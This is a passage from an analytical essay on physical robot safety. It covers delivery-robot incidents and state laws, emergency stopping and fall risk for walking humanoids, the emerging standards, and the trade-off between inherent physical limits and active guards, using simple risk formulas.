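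A robot can also put people at risk by standing still. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians* describes a complaint from a student in a wheelchair, who said a Starship robot had trapped her in the road by stopping on a dropped kerb, the only place where she could get back onto the pavement. Starship paused its Pittsburgh trial and later resumed it. This is one person's account, but it is plausible. Although stopping is the safe state for most machines, a robot that stops on a dropped kerb can leave someone else in traffic, so it has to recognise where it is and move off.

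### Injuries per delivery

It is hard to judge how dangerous these robots are from a handful of bad incidents without a count of the trips that went well. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), no American federal agency tracks complaints about delivery robots, leaving state and local bodies to collect them. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center lists inconsistent incident reporting among the gaps in how cities govern the robots. As a result, there is no official injury rate per mile or per delivery, and the best available figures come from the companies.

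Serve Robotics makes a pavement robot that holds up to four large pizzas. The company had deployed more than 2,000 of them in the United States by December 2025 (The Robot Report, *Serve Robotics has deployed 2,000+ delivery robots across the U.S*, 2025). After one of its robots broke a bus shelter in Chicago, Serve said it had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident".

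Suppose that this means at least 200,000 deliveries. The rule for trials without a failure then gives an upper limit, with 95 percent confidence, of

3 / 200,000 ≈ 1 serious incident in 67,000 deliveries

That is useful evidence if the count is complete, but Serve decides what counts as serious, and someone who trips over a robot and goes to hospital that evening may never tell the company. Serve also reports completing 99.8 percent of its deliveries, but this measures whether the food arrived, not whether the robot knocked anyone down on the way.

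Starship's robots make 100,000 road crossings a day and have made about 200 million in total. With so many crossings, even a very reliable safeguard will fail in public. If one crossing in ten million went dangerously wrong, the fleet would have a dangerous crossing about once every hundred days. The Tallinn crash is consistent with a rate that low, but also with a much higher one if the other mistakes happened on empty roads.

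### Laws in pounds and miles per hour

American legislators usually call these robots "personal delivery devices" and limit their weight and speed. Washington state capped the weight at 120 pounds. Pennsylvania's law, which took effect without the governor's signature in 2020, allows robots of up to 550 pounds to travel at up to 12 miles per hour on pavements and 25 on roads. Pittsburgh City Paper called it one of the least restrictive in the country, though Florida allowed 15 miles per hour on pavements.

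Two bills from 2026 would set somewhat lower weight and speed limits than Pennsylvania's. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to personal delivery devices* (2026) proposes limits of 500 pounds and 10 miles per hour in pedestrian areas, with 20 miles per hour elsewhere. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2026) proposes limits of 400 pounds and 6 miles per hour on pavements, with 9 miles per hour on crossings. The table gives the kinetic energy of an empty robot at each limit.

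| Law or bill | Weight | On pavements | Energy | Higher limit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 550 lb | 12 mph | 3,600 J | 25 mph, roads | 15,600 J |
| Kentucky bill | 500 lb | 10 mph | 2,300 J | 20 mph, other areas | 9,100 J |
| New York bill | 400 lb | 6 mph | 650 J | 9 mph, crossings | 1,470 J |

A robot at Washington's weight limit would carry about 200 joules of kinetic energy at New York's proposed pavement speed. Pennsylvania permits 18 times as much on the pavement, which is about 130 times what a Starship robot carries. Permitted weights have risen a great deal since the more cautious early laws, but not steadily, because both 2026 bills set lower limits than Pennsylvania already allowed. Pennsylvania's law and both bills would still admit the 350-pound Dot, which weighs nearly three times Washington's limit.

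The weight limits apply to an empty robot. Dot's 30 pounds of cargo make little difference, but neither bill limits the load, so a company could legally build a light robot that carries heavy goods.

The speed limits are more worrying than the weight limits, judging by the crash tests. Even Washington's limit of 120 pounds (54 kilograms) is well above the range in which making a robot lighter helps protect a child's head, though the limit still matters for the risk of knocking people over or compressing their chests. New York's speed limit of 6 miles per hour (2.7 metres per second) is not far below the speed that produced the serious injuries in Biel. Pennsylvania's limit of 12 miles per hour (5.4 metres per second) is much faster than anything Paez-Granados and Billard tested. Eric Boerer of the advocacy group Bike Pittsburgh objected that people walk at only 3 or 4 miles per hour, and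 that some of these robots can be as big as a refrigerator.

A speed limit that changes with location also isn't a physical bound. A robot that may travel at 25 miles per hour on the road needs a motor that can reach 25, so only software holds it to 12 on the pavement, and that software has to detect which surface the robot is on. The 2025 industrial robot standard handles this better because it classifies robots by the maximum their hardware can do. A state could do the same by reserving pavements for robots whose hardware can't exceed walking speed, though Dot would then have to make its deliveries from the kerb.

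The laws also require safeguards. Kentucky's bill would require brakes, lights and a human who can monitor and take control of the robot. DoorDash launched Dot without remote driving, so the company would probably have to add it. Both bills would require at least $100,000 of liability insurance, whether the robot weighs 44 pounds or several hundred. An insurer may charge more for the heavier robot, but a person it injures is not guaranteed a larger payment.

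### Local bans

A city with narrow pavements may want tighter limits than its state sets, or no robots at all. Pennsylvania's law gave cities no clear way to write their own rules, although Pittsburgh's transport director said the city was trying to assert some control. Kentucky's bill would bar local governments from imposing any requirement on the robots or their operators.

Louisiana used to let local authorities prohibit delivery robots in the interest of public safety. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 437 (HB 606)* (2026), which took effect on 29 May, lets them regulate the robots but not ban them, as long as their rules are consistent with state law. Companies have a reasonable case for uniform rules, because a robot can't easily change its weight when it crosses a city boundary. But only a local ban removes the hazard completely, and a city that can't impose one has to rely on rules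 about how the robots behave.

New York's bill would leave more to local government. Cities of a million people or more could, for safety reasons, ban robots from an area no larger than a community district, one of New York City's local districts. Smaller cities, towns and villages could ban them from specified areas for the same reason. The largest cities could also require companies to provide data on deliveries, routes and incidents, which would be enough to calculate the missing injury rate.

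## Walking robots, for which cutting the power is not safe

A wheeled delivery robot stays upright and in place when it loses power, but a two-legged robot falls over. This is a problem for most of the guards that engineers know how to build, because those guards work by switching something off.

EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 uses the motors to stop the machine and then cuts the power. Category 2 stops the machine the same way but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be Category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. A punch press with its power off is harmless even if its controller has failed.

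Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call the assumption that cutting the power is safe "fail-passive" and point out that it does not hold for walking robots. A walking robot's safe state is standing still, which requires a battery, motors, sensors and a program that keeps correcting its balance. If the emergency is a fault in one of these, the robot needs the faulty part to stop safely.

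The corrections can't wait, either. A robot that has begun to tip behaves like an upside-down pendulum, and its lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each interval of

T = √(h/g)

where h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the centre of mass at 65 centimetres, T is 0.26 seconds, so the lean grows about sevenfold in half a second. The same quantity determines how far ahead a moving robot must put its foot to stop in a single step:

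distance = speed × √(h/g)

This distance is 26 centimetres at 1 metre per second, which is an easy step, and 77 centimetres at 3 metres per second, which is a very long step for a robot of that height.

### The Siemens cell

Ding and colleagues at Siemens investigated how much of a humanoid's emergency stop they could assess with existing methods. Their robot, a small Chinese humanoid called the Unitree G1, carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain covered the open side. If anyone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a wireless message to the robot. Software on the robot's onboard computer then commanded the walking program to halt and stand.

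They compared this chain with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, in which two monitored switches cut the power. The failure rates in the table are for the reference design, and the researchers haven't recalculated them for the G1 cell.

| Part of the chain | Dangerous failures per billion hours, ordinary machine | Equivalent in the G1 cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | Light curtain and emergency stop; standard methods apply |
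| Evaluation | 5.0 | Safety controller; standard methods apply |
| Reaction | 1.45 (two switches) | Wireless message and balance program; no known rate |
| Total | 7.35 | No known rate |

A total of 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours would mean one in about 15,500 years of continuous running, which is well within the highest performance level, e. The figure for the robot is missing, and it matters more than all the others. If the G1 failed to stop safely once in 10,000 hours, its rate would be 100,000 failures per billion hours, and a better light curtain would make no noticeable difference.

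Nobody can yet supply the figure, for several reasons. The maker's balance program is proprietary, and nobody has established how often it fails or how many of its faults it detects. It runs on an ordinary commercial computer with no safety rating. Whether the program succeeds also depends on when the stop command arrives. With both feet on the ground the robot can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it has to finish the step first. Stopping too hard can knock the robot over.

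Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's stop to Category 1. Category 2 seems closer, because the power has to stay on while the robot stands. A Category 2 stop doesn't qualify as an emergency stop.

The robot also takes up most of the stopping time:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Setting |
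| Safety controller decides | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a timeout of up to 192 ms | Measured; setting |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measured on video |

The slowest times add up to about 1.1 seconds if the message arrives promptly, or about 1.27 seconds if it takes as long as the timeout allows. In 1.27 seconds, a person walking at the standard 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres. The designer also has to add an allowance for reach and for the robot walking towards the person, so the light curtain may have to stand some way outside a cell this small.

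The researchers also broke the wireless connection in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about one in four.

### Brooks and the 3-metre rule

Rodney Brooks, the founder of Rethink Robotics, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that people should stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. Today's humanoids are stiff, and when one starts to tip, its strong motors put energy into its limbs to recover its balance. If it recovers, its legs push against the ground and get rid of that energy over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it doesn't, its legs swing freely and hit whatever is in the way.

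People often feel safe standing beside half-size humanoids, and Brooks thinks this misleads them about larger ones. Doubling every length of a robot multiplies its volume, and therefore its mass, by eight. Brooks estimates that the larger robot then needs eight times the energy, or more if its legs have to be proportionally thicker to carry the weight.

Eight is the right factor for limbs that move at the same speed, because kinetic energy is proportional to mass. It is too low for a fall. The energy of a falling body is

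E = mgh

and doubling the robot's size doubles the height h as well as multiplying the mass m by eight, so the energy rises 16-fold. The table uses round figures for the robots and puts the centre of mass halfway up.

| Robot | Mass | Height | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact half-size copy of a full-size humanoid | 8.75 kg | 0.875 m | 38 J |
| Small humanoid, similar to a G1 | 35 kg | 1.3 m | 220 J |
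| Full-size humanoid | 70 kg | 1.75 m | 600 J |

The small humanoid is much taller and heavier than a true half-size copy of the full-size one, so the full-size robot falls with less than three times as much energy. Brooks's argument is physically correct, but it exaggerates the difference in fall energy between these two robots. It may also make the small one sound safer than it is, since its 220-joule fall has about eight times the energy of a Starship delivery robot moving at full speed.

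Speed gives a similar picture. If a robot topples like a rigid pole of length L, its head reaches the floor at

v = √(3gL)

or 6.2 metres per second for the small robot and 7.2 for the large one. A standing adult would be hit earlier in the fall and more slowly, but a toddler might not. The fastest collisions in the Swiss crash tests, at 3.1 metres per second, were already enough to cause serious chest injuries in a child.

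The 3-metre distance itself looks about right. A full-size robot, 1.75 metres tall and walking at 1 metre per second, could travel 1.1 metres during a stop as slow as the G1's slowest, then topple forward. Its head would land 2.85 metres from where the stop began, and outstretched arms would reach further.

A commenter on Brooks's post asked why the robot couldn't cut its motors as soon as it sensed a fall. Brooks replied that the limbs already have their kinetic energy by then, "like an axe falling on you". Another commenter, apparently from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, called 24 months a conservative estimate for an industrial robot that could safely leave its cell. Brooks, who had once stood too close to a falling Digit, doubted it would happen that soon. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest, but his calculation doesn't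 depend on it.

### Making the fall less harmful

The proposed remedies work in different ways, and only some of them keep working when the robot's software fails.

| Remedy | What it changes | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter body | Energy of the fall | Physical bound |
| Tendon-driven limbs | Mass of the moving limbs | Physical bound |
| Stable base | Whether the robot falls when the power fails | Physical bound |
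| Soft cover | Force of the contact | Passive safeguard |
| Kneeling near people | Height of the fall | Guard |
| Controlled falling | How the robot lands | Guard |
| Monitor that predicts whether a stop will work | Choice between stopping and falling | Guard |

Reducing the weight has the most direct effect. A 1.7-metre-tall robot weighing only 30 kilograms, like 1X's NEO, would fall with about 250 joules of energy, little more than the small humanoid. Tendons mainly lighten the limbs and may not reduce the robot's total weight.

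A soft cover can't absorb much of the energy when a full-size robot falls, though it is more useful against a flailing arm. Five centimetres of padding that pushes back with a steady 1,000 newtons absorbs 50 joules, a twelfth of the fall's energy.

A wide base with three or more wheels gives the robot back its passive safe state, because it stays upright with the power off. Brooks expects future humanoids to have wheels for feet, "at first two, and later maybe more". The number matters, since a robot that balances on two wheels side by side still falls when the power fails. Even a stable base can tip if the robot brakes too hard. The limit is

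greatest deceleration = gb/h

where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the base. With b at 25 centimetres and h at 80, the robot can brake at about 3 metres per second squared, enough to stop from walking speed within 20 centimetres. The price is that it can't climb stairs and needs wider gaps to pass through. For a factory floor or a warehouse, that is usually a good bargain.

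Agility has tried to reduce the height of the fall instead. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company introduced a humanoid in September that is designed to work close to people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If it can rest on its knees without balancing, this is a clever way to reach a passive safe state, but it has to notice the person first and get down without falling.

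Other companies are adding sensors. Generative Bionics, an Italian firm, has covered its humanoid with a skin that detects touch, pressure and nearby objects, and plans to test it in a shipyard in early 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). The skin can help the robot avoid pushing someone, but it does not keep the robot upright.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

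A robot mid-stride may be unable to stop without falling. Two research groups have trained neural networks to recognise when this is so.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded a G1 humanoid carrying objects from a conveyor. They replayed moments from the recordings in a simulator, triggered a stop at each one, and noted whether the robot reached a standing pose without falling or hitting anything. They trained a neural network to predict the result and kept adding examples of the kind it got wrong. While the robot works, the monitor can trigger a stop before the robot enters a state from which stopping would fail.

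On five new runs by the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1 percent of the unsafe states but only 70 percent of the safe ones, so it would often interrupt the work. In simulation, a stricter setting caught 99.4 percent of unsafe states and approved 62 percent of safe ones. When friction between foot and floor was higher than in the monitor's training, its detection of unsafe states fell from 89 to 75 percent. The unsafe cases were mostly collisions, in which the robot's upper body hit something during the stop while its legs stayed still, so the results are less informative about falls than one would expect from the monitor's purpose.

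Sun and colleagues argue that detection above 99 percent satisfies safety integrity level 2, the second of four grades. That figure comes from simulation, and on the real robot the monitor missed nearly 6 percent. A safety grade also has to cover faults in the monitor's computer and sensors. Three of these researchers later co-wrote the Siemens study, which concludes that such a monitor doesn't by itself provide an argument a certifier could accept.

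In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a program to stop the G1, along with two networks that predict whether the stop will succeed. The robot attempts a stop only if both networks have predicted success for each of the last five readings, which span a tenth of a second. Otherwise it goes into a damped fall, in which the motors resist movement.

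The stopping program succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated attempts from movements it hadn't trained on. It worked well at speeds below 2 metres per second and reached its limit between 2 and 3, roughly where the single-step formula gives very long steps. Of the stops that were going to fail, the networks wrongly approved 3.9 percent (31 of 797) on familiar movements and 18.5 percent on unfamiliar ones.

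In the test on familiar movements, the networks also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. Always attempting to stop would have produced 797 falls in 16,161 trials, while following the networks would have produced 2,288, nearly all of them damped. Whether this is better for a person standing nearby depends on how much gentler a damped fall is than a failed stop, which Long and colleagues didn't measure. Much of the research on controlled falling has aimed to protect the robot, and the landing that best protects its joints may not be the safest for a bystander.

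They also tried 150 stops on a real G1, each at a risky moment in one of five movements. The robot fell 28 times out of 30 on the hardest movement and 5 times out of 90 on the three easiest. For the second-hardest, the paper gives both 1 fall in 30 and a failure rate of 50 percent. The researchers had no log of the robot's position, so they inferred the falls from the networks' own readings, which makes this weak evidence about the networks' accuracy. Even the failure rate of about 6 percent on the three easiest movements is far too high for an emergency stop that people rely on.

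### Standards in late 2026

Robotics & Automation News cites a forecast that more than 50,000 humanoids will ship in 2026. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects some humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months, before the safety rules are ready.

The most relevant standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. According to ISO's original proposal, it is necessary because the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in factories. The standard was still a working draft in June 2025, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* now lists it as a committee draft. It applies only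 to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't cover a humanoid in someone's home.

In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that, according to a guide, none of five relevant ISO texts had been published. A new edition of ISO 13482 was at the final approval stage, while ISO 25785-1 had no publication date.

China is moving faster. It approved six national standards for humanoids in the autumn, including one on how they perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a government draft that proposes at least 100 standards by 2028. The standards cover much more than safety, including terminology, interfaces and performance tests, so their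 number is little evidence that anyone has solved the problem of stopping a walking robot safely.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, the law will take effect before the standards are ready. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and the recent delays to parts of the EU's AI Act don't affect that date. Before selling a machine, manufacturers must assess its risks, document how they dealt with them, and declare that the machine conforms. They must reduce the risks in the same three steps as in ISO 12100, starting with inherently safe design.

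Walking robots may have difficulty meeting two requirements that the regulation carries over from the directive: an interruption of the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall over in use. The regulation also requires an independent body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A stop monitor that keeps learning after sale would probably need this assessment, but one with a fixed network might not.

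Manufacturers normally show that they comply by following a harmonised standard, which gives them a legal presumption of conformity. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a project, begun in March 2026, to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard, but the international text has to be finished first. Until then, the maker of a walking robot has to argue directly from the regulation that a power failure won't hurt anyone. That argument is much easier to make if a fence keeps people far enough away that the robot can't hit them when it falls.

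## When a physical bound does better than a guard

The maker of a walking robot can spend its money on a better stop monitor or on a lighter robot. A simple formula helps to compare the two, and it works equally well for robot arms and chemical plants:

harm per year = N × m × h

N is the number of demands per year, m is the share that the guard misses, and h is the average harm per miss. The basic idea is standard. Lecture notes from the University of Pisa, for example, multiply the chance that a process fails by the chance that its protection is unavailable.

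A guard misses some dangers because it can't recognise them and others because it fails. If u is the share it can't recognise and p is its probability of failure on the rest, then

m = u + (1 − u)p

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has 10,000 demands a year, and that its guard can't recognise 5 percent of them and fails on 1 percent of the rest.

m = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

About 595 dangers get through, including 500 that the guard can't recognise. Making the guard ten times as reliable cuts p to 0.1 percent, but about 510 still get through.

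A physical bound reduces the harm from each miss, whatever u and p are. The table uses assumed averages of one working day lost per miss without a bound and a tenth of a day with one.

| Design | Dangers that get through | Working days lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 595 | 595 |
| Guard ten times as reliable | 510 | 510 |
| Guard with half the blind share | 348 | 348 |
| Original guard and a bound | 595 | 60 |
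| Bound with no guard | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The last row shows the risk of relying on a weak bound alone. Without a guard, every demand leads to a contact, so the bound has to make each contact at least 17 times less harmful (1 divided by 0.0595) to match the original guard. To match a guard that misses one demand in 10,000, it would have to make each contact 10,000 times less harmful.

### Dangers nobody specified

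The blind share is usually the hardest number to estimate. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a low-pressure alarm on a water supply used for firefighting. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The alarm was in working order, but its designers had chosen to measure pressure when they wanted to know whether water was available.

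Mistakes like this are common among recorded failures. The British safety regulator analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the main cause was inadequate specification in 44 percent of them, changes after commissioning in 20 percent, and operation and maintenance in 15 percent. The analysis dates from 1995, though HSE's *Out of control* (2003) maintains that its findings still apply. The percentages are shares of the failures that happened, so they don't provide a value for u, and the sample is small. But they suggest that a designer who only buys more durable parts is neglecting the larger problem.

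Robots that do many different jobs will probably have larger blind shares. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a force sensor can detect an overload but can't verify that the robot has understood its task. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can't smell whether milk has gone off before serving it. A weak arm wouldn't help either, because limiting its force only protects people from being hit or squeezed too hard.

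Uncertainty about the blind share also counts in favour of a bound. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that a guard misses 1 percent of dangers, but sees a 10 percent chance that it misses 40 percent. The average is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%

More than four-fifths of this comes from the possibility that the engineer has badly misjudged the guard. Hendershot makes a similar point without numbers in *Rethink your approach to process safety* (Chemical Processing, 2007), arguing that as long as the hazard is there, an accident can happen in a way no expert has thought of.

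### Neglected and defeated guards

Hendershot also suggests that maintaining protective systems over a plant's whole life may be the chemical industry's biggest safety challenge. The low mass of a light arm doesn't depend on such maintenance. But if a company stops testing a guard that averages one hidden failure per million hours, the chance that it has failed after ten years is about 8 percent, compared with an average of 0.44 percent under yearly tests.

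Many users also disable guards. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2 percent of machines, and permanently on 10 percent. In woodworking and metalworking, the total was 39.6 percent. Just over half knew of a case where a manager was aware that a safeguard had been defeated, and about a fifth had seen the machine manufacturer's staff defeat one.

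These are estimates from people who chose to answer, many of them recruited at trade fairs or through social media, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They are still large enough to matter. If the guard in the example is permanently off on a tenth of the machines, and demands are spread evenly, the missed share becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0595 ≈ 0.154

About 1,540 dangers now get through instead of 595. Temporarily defeating a protective device may be worse than the share of machines affected suggests, because respondents most often associated it with clearing faults, when people's hands are likely to be near moving parts. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a summary of the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to tampering with protective devices.

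Workers usually have a reason for defeating a guard. DGUV explains that they do it when the guard slows a job down or makes it impossible, for instance when they need to watch the machine move to find a fault. A physical bound, such as a small motor, can also slow work down, but a worker can't defeat it with a piece of tape and would have to fit a bigger motor.

### Harm that comes too fast

A guard that detects a danger but acts too late still counts as having missed it. If every contact does its damage before the machine can respond, m is 1, and the only way to reduce the harm is to make contacts fewer or gentler.

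Faster electronics help with clamping injuries. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a controller that checks the arm's position, speed and forces 1,000 times a second and can change its behaviour in under a millisecond. It is meant to act before the manufacturer's emergency stop locks the brakes and traps the person. But when an arm strikes a hand, the force peaks in about 4 milliseconds, and motors can't stop a heavy arm that quickly.

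### Many demands

The number of demands multiplies the harm under either design, so it doesn't change which one is less harmful. It does affect whether a bound is worth adding. In the example, adding the bound to the original guard saves about 535 working days a year, but with only 100 demands a year it would save about five. If the bound slows the machine enough to lose 50 days of work a year, it is clearly worth having in the first case but hard to justify in the second.

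When a guard is needed often, the hazards it can't detect also become a bigger problem relative to breakdowns. HSE's *Control systems* distinguishes guards needed no more than once a year from those needed more often. If a guard is used daily, people soon notice when it sticks, but a camera that doesn't recognise reflective strips can keep missing everyone who wears them.

### Severe worst cases

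The average number of deaths per year can hide the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose accidents at one factory kill one worker every ten years, while another factory has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Both average 0.1 deaths a year, so they are equally harmful under the formula.

Even without any special horror of large disasters, there is good reason to worry more about the second factory, because nobody can check a figure of 1 in 100,000 years from experience. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the factory averages ten deaths a year but could still run for decades without any sign of the mistake. An error of the same size at the first factory would mean ten deaths every year, and people would notice within months. Keeping less dangerous material on site limits the toll at the second factory even if the estimate is wrong, as it would have done at Bhopal.

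### When the guard is the better choice

Hendershot uses the airliner as an example of a hazard that can't be designed out. Its speed gives it enough energy to cause terrible damage, but speed is also the reason people fly. A speed limit low enough to make a crash harmless would keep the plane on the ground. Flying is still very safe because airlines, manufacturers and regulators have made the share of dangerous events that their safeguards miss extremely small. They did this over a long time, by carefully investigating accidents, and a new kind of machine doesn't start with that experience.

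A guard is also a good choice when the danger is simple and develops slowly. Hendershot describes a switch one foot below the top of a storage tank, which stops the pump before the tank overflows. In a tank 10 metres across, that last foot holds about 24 cubic metres, and a pump delivering 100 cubic metres an hour takes 14 minutes to fill it. That is long enough for a slow valve to close, or for an operator who hears an alarm to walk over and turn the pump off. The switch can stick, but regular tests will find that. Building a tank that could never overflow would cost much more and achieve little.

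Guards can reduce a machine's usefulness too. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a robot relying entirely on avoiding contact may stop or back away so often that nobody can work with it. A fair comparison therefore has to include work lost to false alarms as well as to a weaker motor.

### Kletz's case for avoidance

Kletz thought that the best way to prevent a leak was to use so little of a material that "it hardly matters if it all leaks out". In the formula, this brings h close to zero, so N and m hardly matter either. The argument is sound wherever such a reduction is possible, but there is disagreement about how often that is.

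Some physical bounds don't make a system less useful. Kletz gives the example of waterworks that control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Too much sulphuric acid would make the water dangerous, so the dose needs careful control. Surplus carbon dioxide doesn't dissolve, so nobody can overdose the water.

Some physical bounds cost money but don't restrict what the plant can do. When oil passes through a control valve, its pressure drops and it can become cold enough to make an ordinary steel pipe brittle. Ellis compares two remedies. The usual one is a temperature sensor that closes an upstream valve, a system the owner has to test and maintain for the life of the plant. The alternative is a steel that stays tough at the lowest temperature the oil could plausibly reach. Ellis recommends starting with the better steel, unless it is too expensive and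 the remaining risk is tolerable. That seems right, although the steel only protects people if the engineers have estimated the lowest temperature correctly.

Kletz didn't claim more than this. He described his suggestions as "aims, not panaceas" and said that inherently safer designs don't guarantee complete safety.

### The case for several layers

Defenders of guards usually rely on more than one. If three independent layers each miss one danger in a hundred, only one danger in a million gets past all three. Hendershot, who would rather remove hazards, agrees that layers of protection have significantly improved the chemical industry's safety record.

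Even two guards designed by separate teams tend to fail together, so their failures can't be assumed to be independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain why in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Some demands are harder to handle than others, and if one guard has just failed, the demand was probably a hard one, which makes the other guard more likely to fail too.

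For example, suppose that 95 percent of demands are easy and each guard misses 0.1 percent of them. The other 5 percent are hard, and each guard misses half. A single guard then misses about 2.6 percent of all demands. Squaring that figure suggests that two guards would miss 0.07 percent. But on the hard demands they both fail a quarter of the time, so together they miss

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0125

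or 1.25 percent, nearly 19 times the figure for independent guards. The second guard halves the number of misses, which may well justify its price, but it doesn't come close to making a heavy, fast machine harmless.

Littlewood and Rushby found a better way to use a second layer. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of software, and regulators required that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might reasonably argue that it contains no design faults.

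If the backup has no design fault, it handles hard demands as well as easy ones. If it does have one, the worst assumption is that it fails every time the main system does. The chance that both fail is therefore no more than the main system's probability of failure multiplied by the probability that the backup has a design fault. With illustrative figures of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, that is at most 1 in 100,000. In practice, an assessor's doubts about the two figures may be linked, which makes the calculation harder, and equipment can still wear out. But designers still have a good reason to keep one layer very simple.

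A physical bound is simpler still, because it doesn't have to detect a demand. A weak motor is equally weak however hard the demand is. But the same design mistake can affect both the bound and the guard. A designer who never thought of children might train the guard's camera only on adults and also choose a speed at which only an adult could withstand a collision.

### Risk that moves elsewhere

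Critics complain that a bound often moves the risk to someone else. Hendershot describes a plant that can buy chlorine in a 90-ton railway tank car or in 90 one-ton cylinders. If every connection has the same small chance of releasing the whole container, the cylinders bring 90 times as many chances of a leak, but each leak is one-ninetieth the size, so the average amount released is the same.

The harm differs, however. A one-ton leak probably wouldn't reach people living several miles away, so the cylinders almost remove their risk. The workers have to make 90 connections instead of one and could breathe in chlorine at any of them. Hendershot says both groups are right about which option is safer for them, so the formula needs a separate calculation for each group.

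The complaint is fair when a bound divides the same hazard into smaller lots or leaves the dangerous work to a person. If a robot is too weak to lift a car door, for example, someone may injure their back lifting it. The complaint is much weaker when the design removes an unnecessary hazard, as when a plant makes a toxic intermediate only as needed instead of storing it.

### Machines that people believe are safe

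A safer machine may also make people careless. *Are Cobots Inherently Safe* blames marketing for many plant managers' belief that every collaborative robot is automatically safe beside their staff. Automation World's *Assessing Cobot Safety* reports a similar complaint, that companies often overlook the risk assessments these robots need.

Neither gives figures for how often this leads to an injury, but the formula implies that carelessness would matter most when the bound does little to reduce the harm of each contact. If a bound makes each contact ten times less harmful, people would have to be careless enough to suffer ten times as many contacts to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely. But if the arm is holding a knife, the bound may not make a contact any less harmful, so any extra contacts would increase the total harm.

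Guards have the same problem. Ellis argues that reliance on many protective layers has led to complacency, and the German survey's evidence that people disable guards is much stronger than any evidence that people ignore the dangers of light robots. Concern about complacency is a good reason to say exactly what a bound protects against, but a weak reason to build a stronger robot.

### Choosing the size of a bound

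The usual solution is to combine the two. The guard prevents most contacts, and the bound is strict enough that a contact the guard misses causes only a tolerable injury. To choose the size of the bound, the designer sets a limit on the harm per year and rearranges the formula:

largest acceptable h = acceptable harm per year / (N × m)

The Swiss crash tests provide some realistic values for a 133-kilogram wheeled robot. Suppose that people step into its path 20 times a year, that its guard misses 5.95 percent of them, as before, and that the robot hits an adult's shin after each miss. The owner will accept at most one broken shin in ten years, or 0.1 a year.

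| Collision speed | Chance that a blow breaks the shin | Fractures per year | Largest missed share that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 8% | 0.10 | 6.3% |
| 1.5 m/s | 15% | 0.18 | 3.3% |
| 3.1 m/s | 33% | 0.39 | 1.5% |

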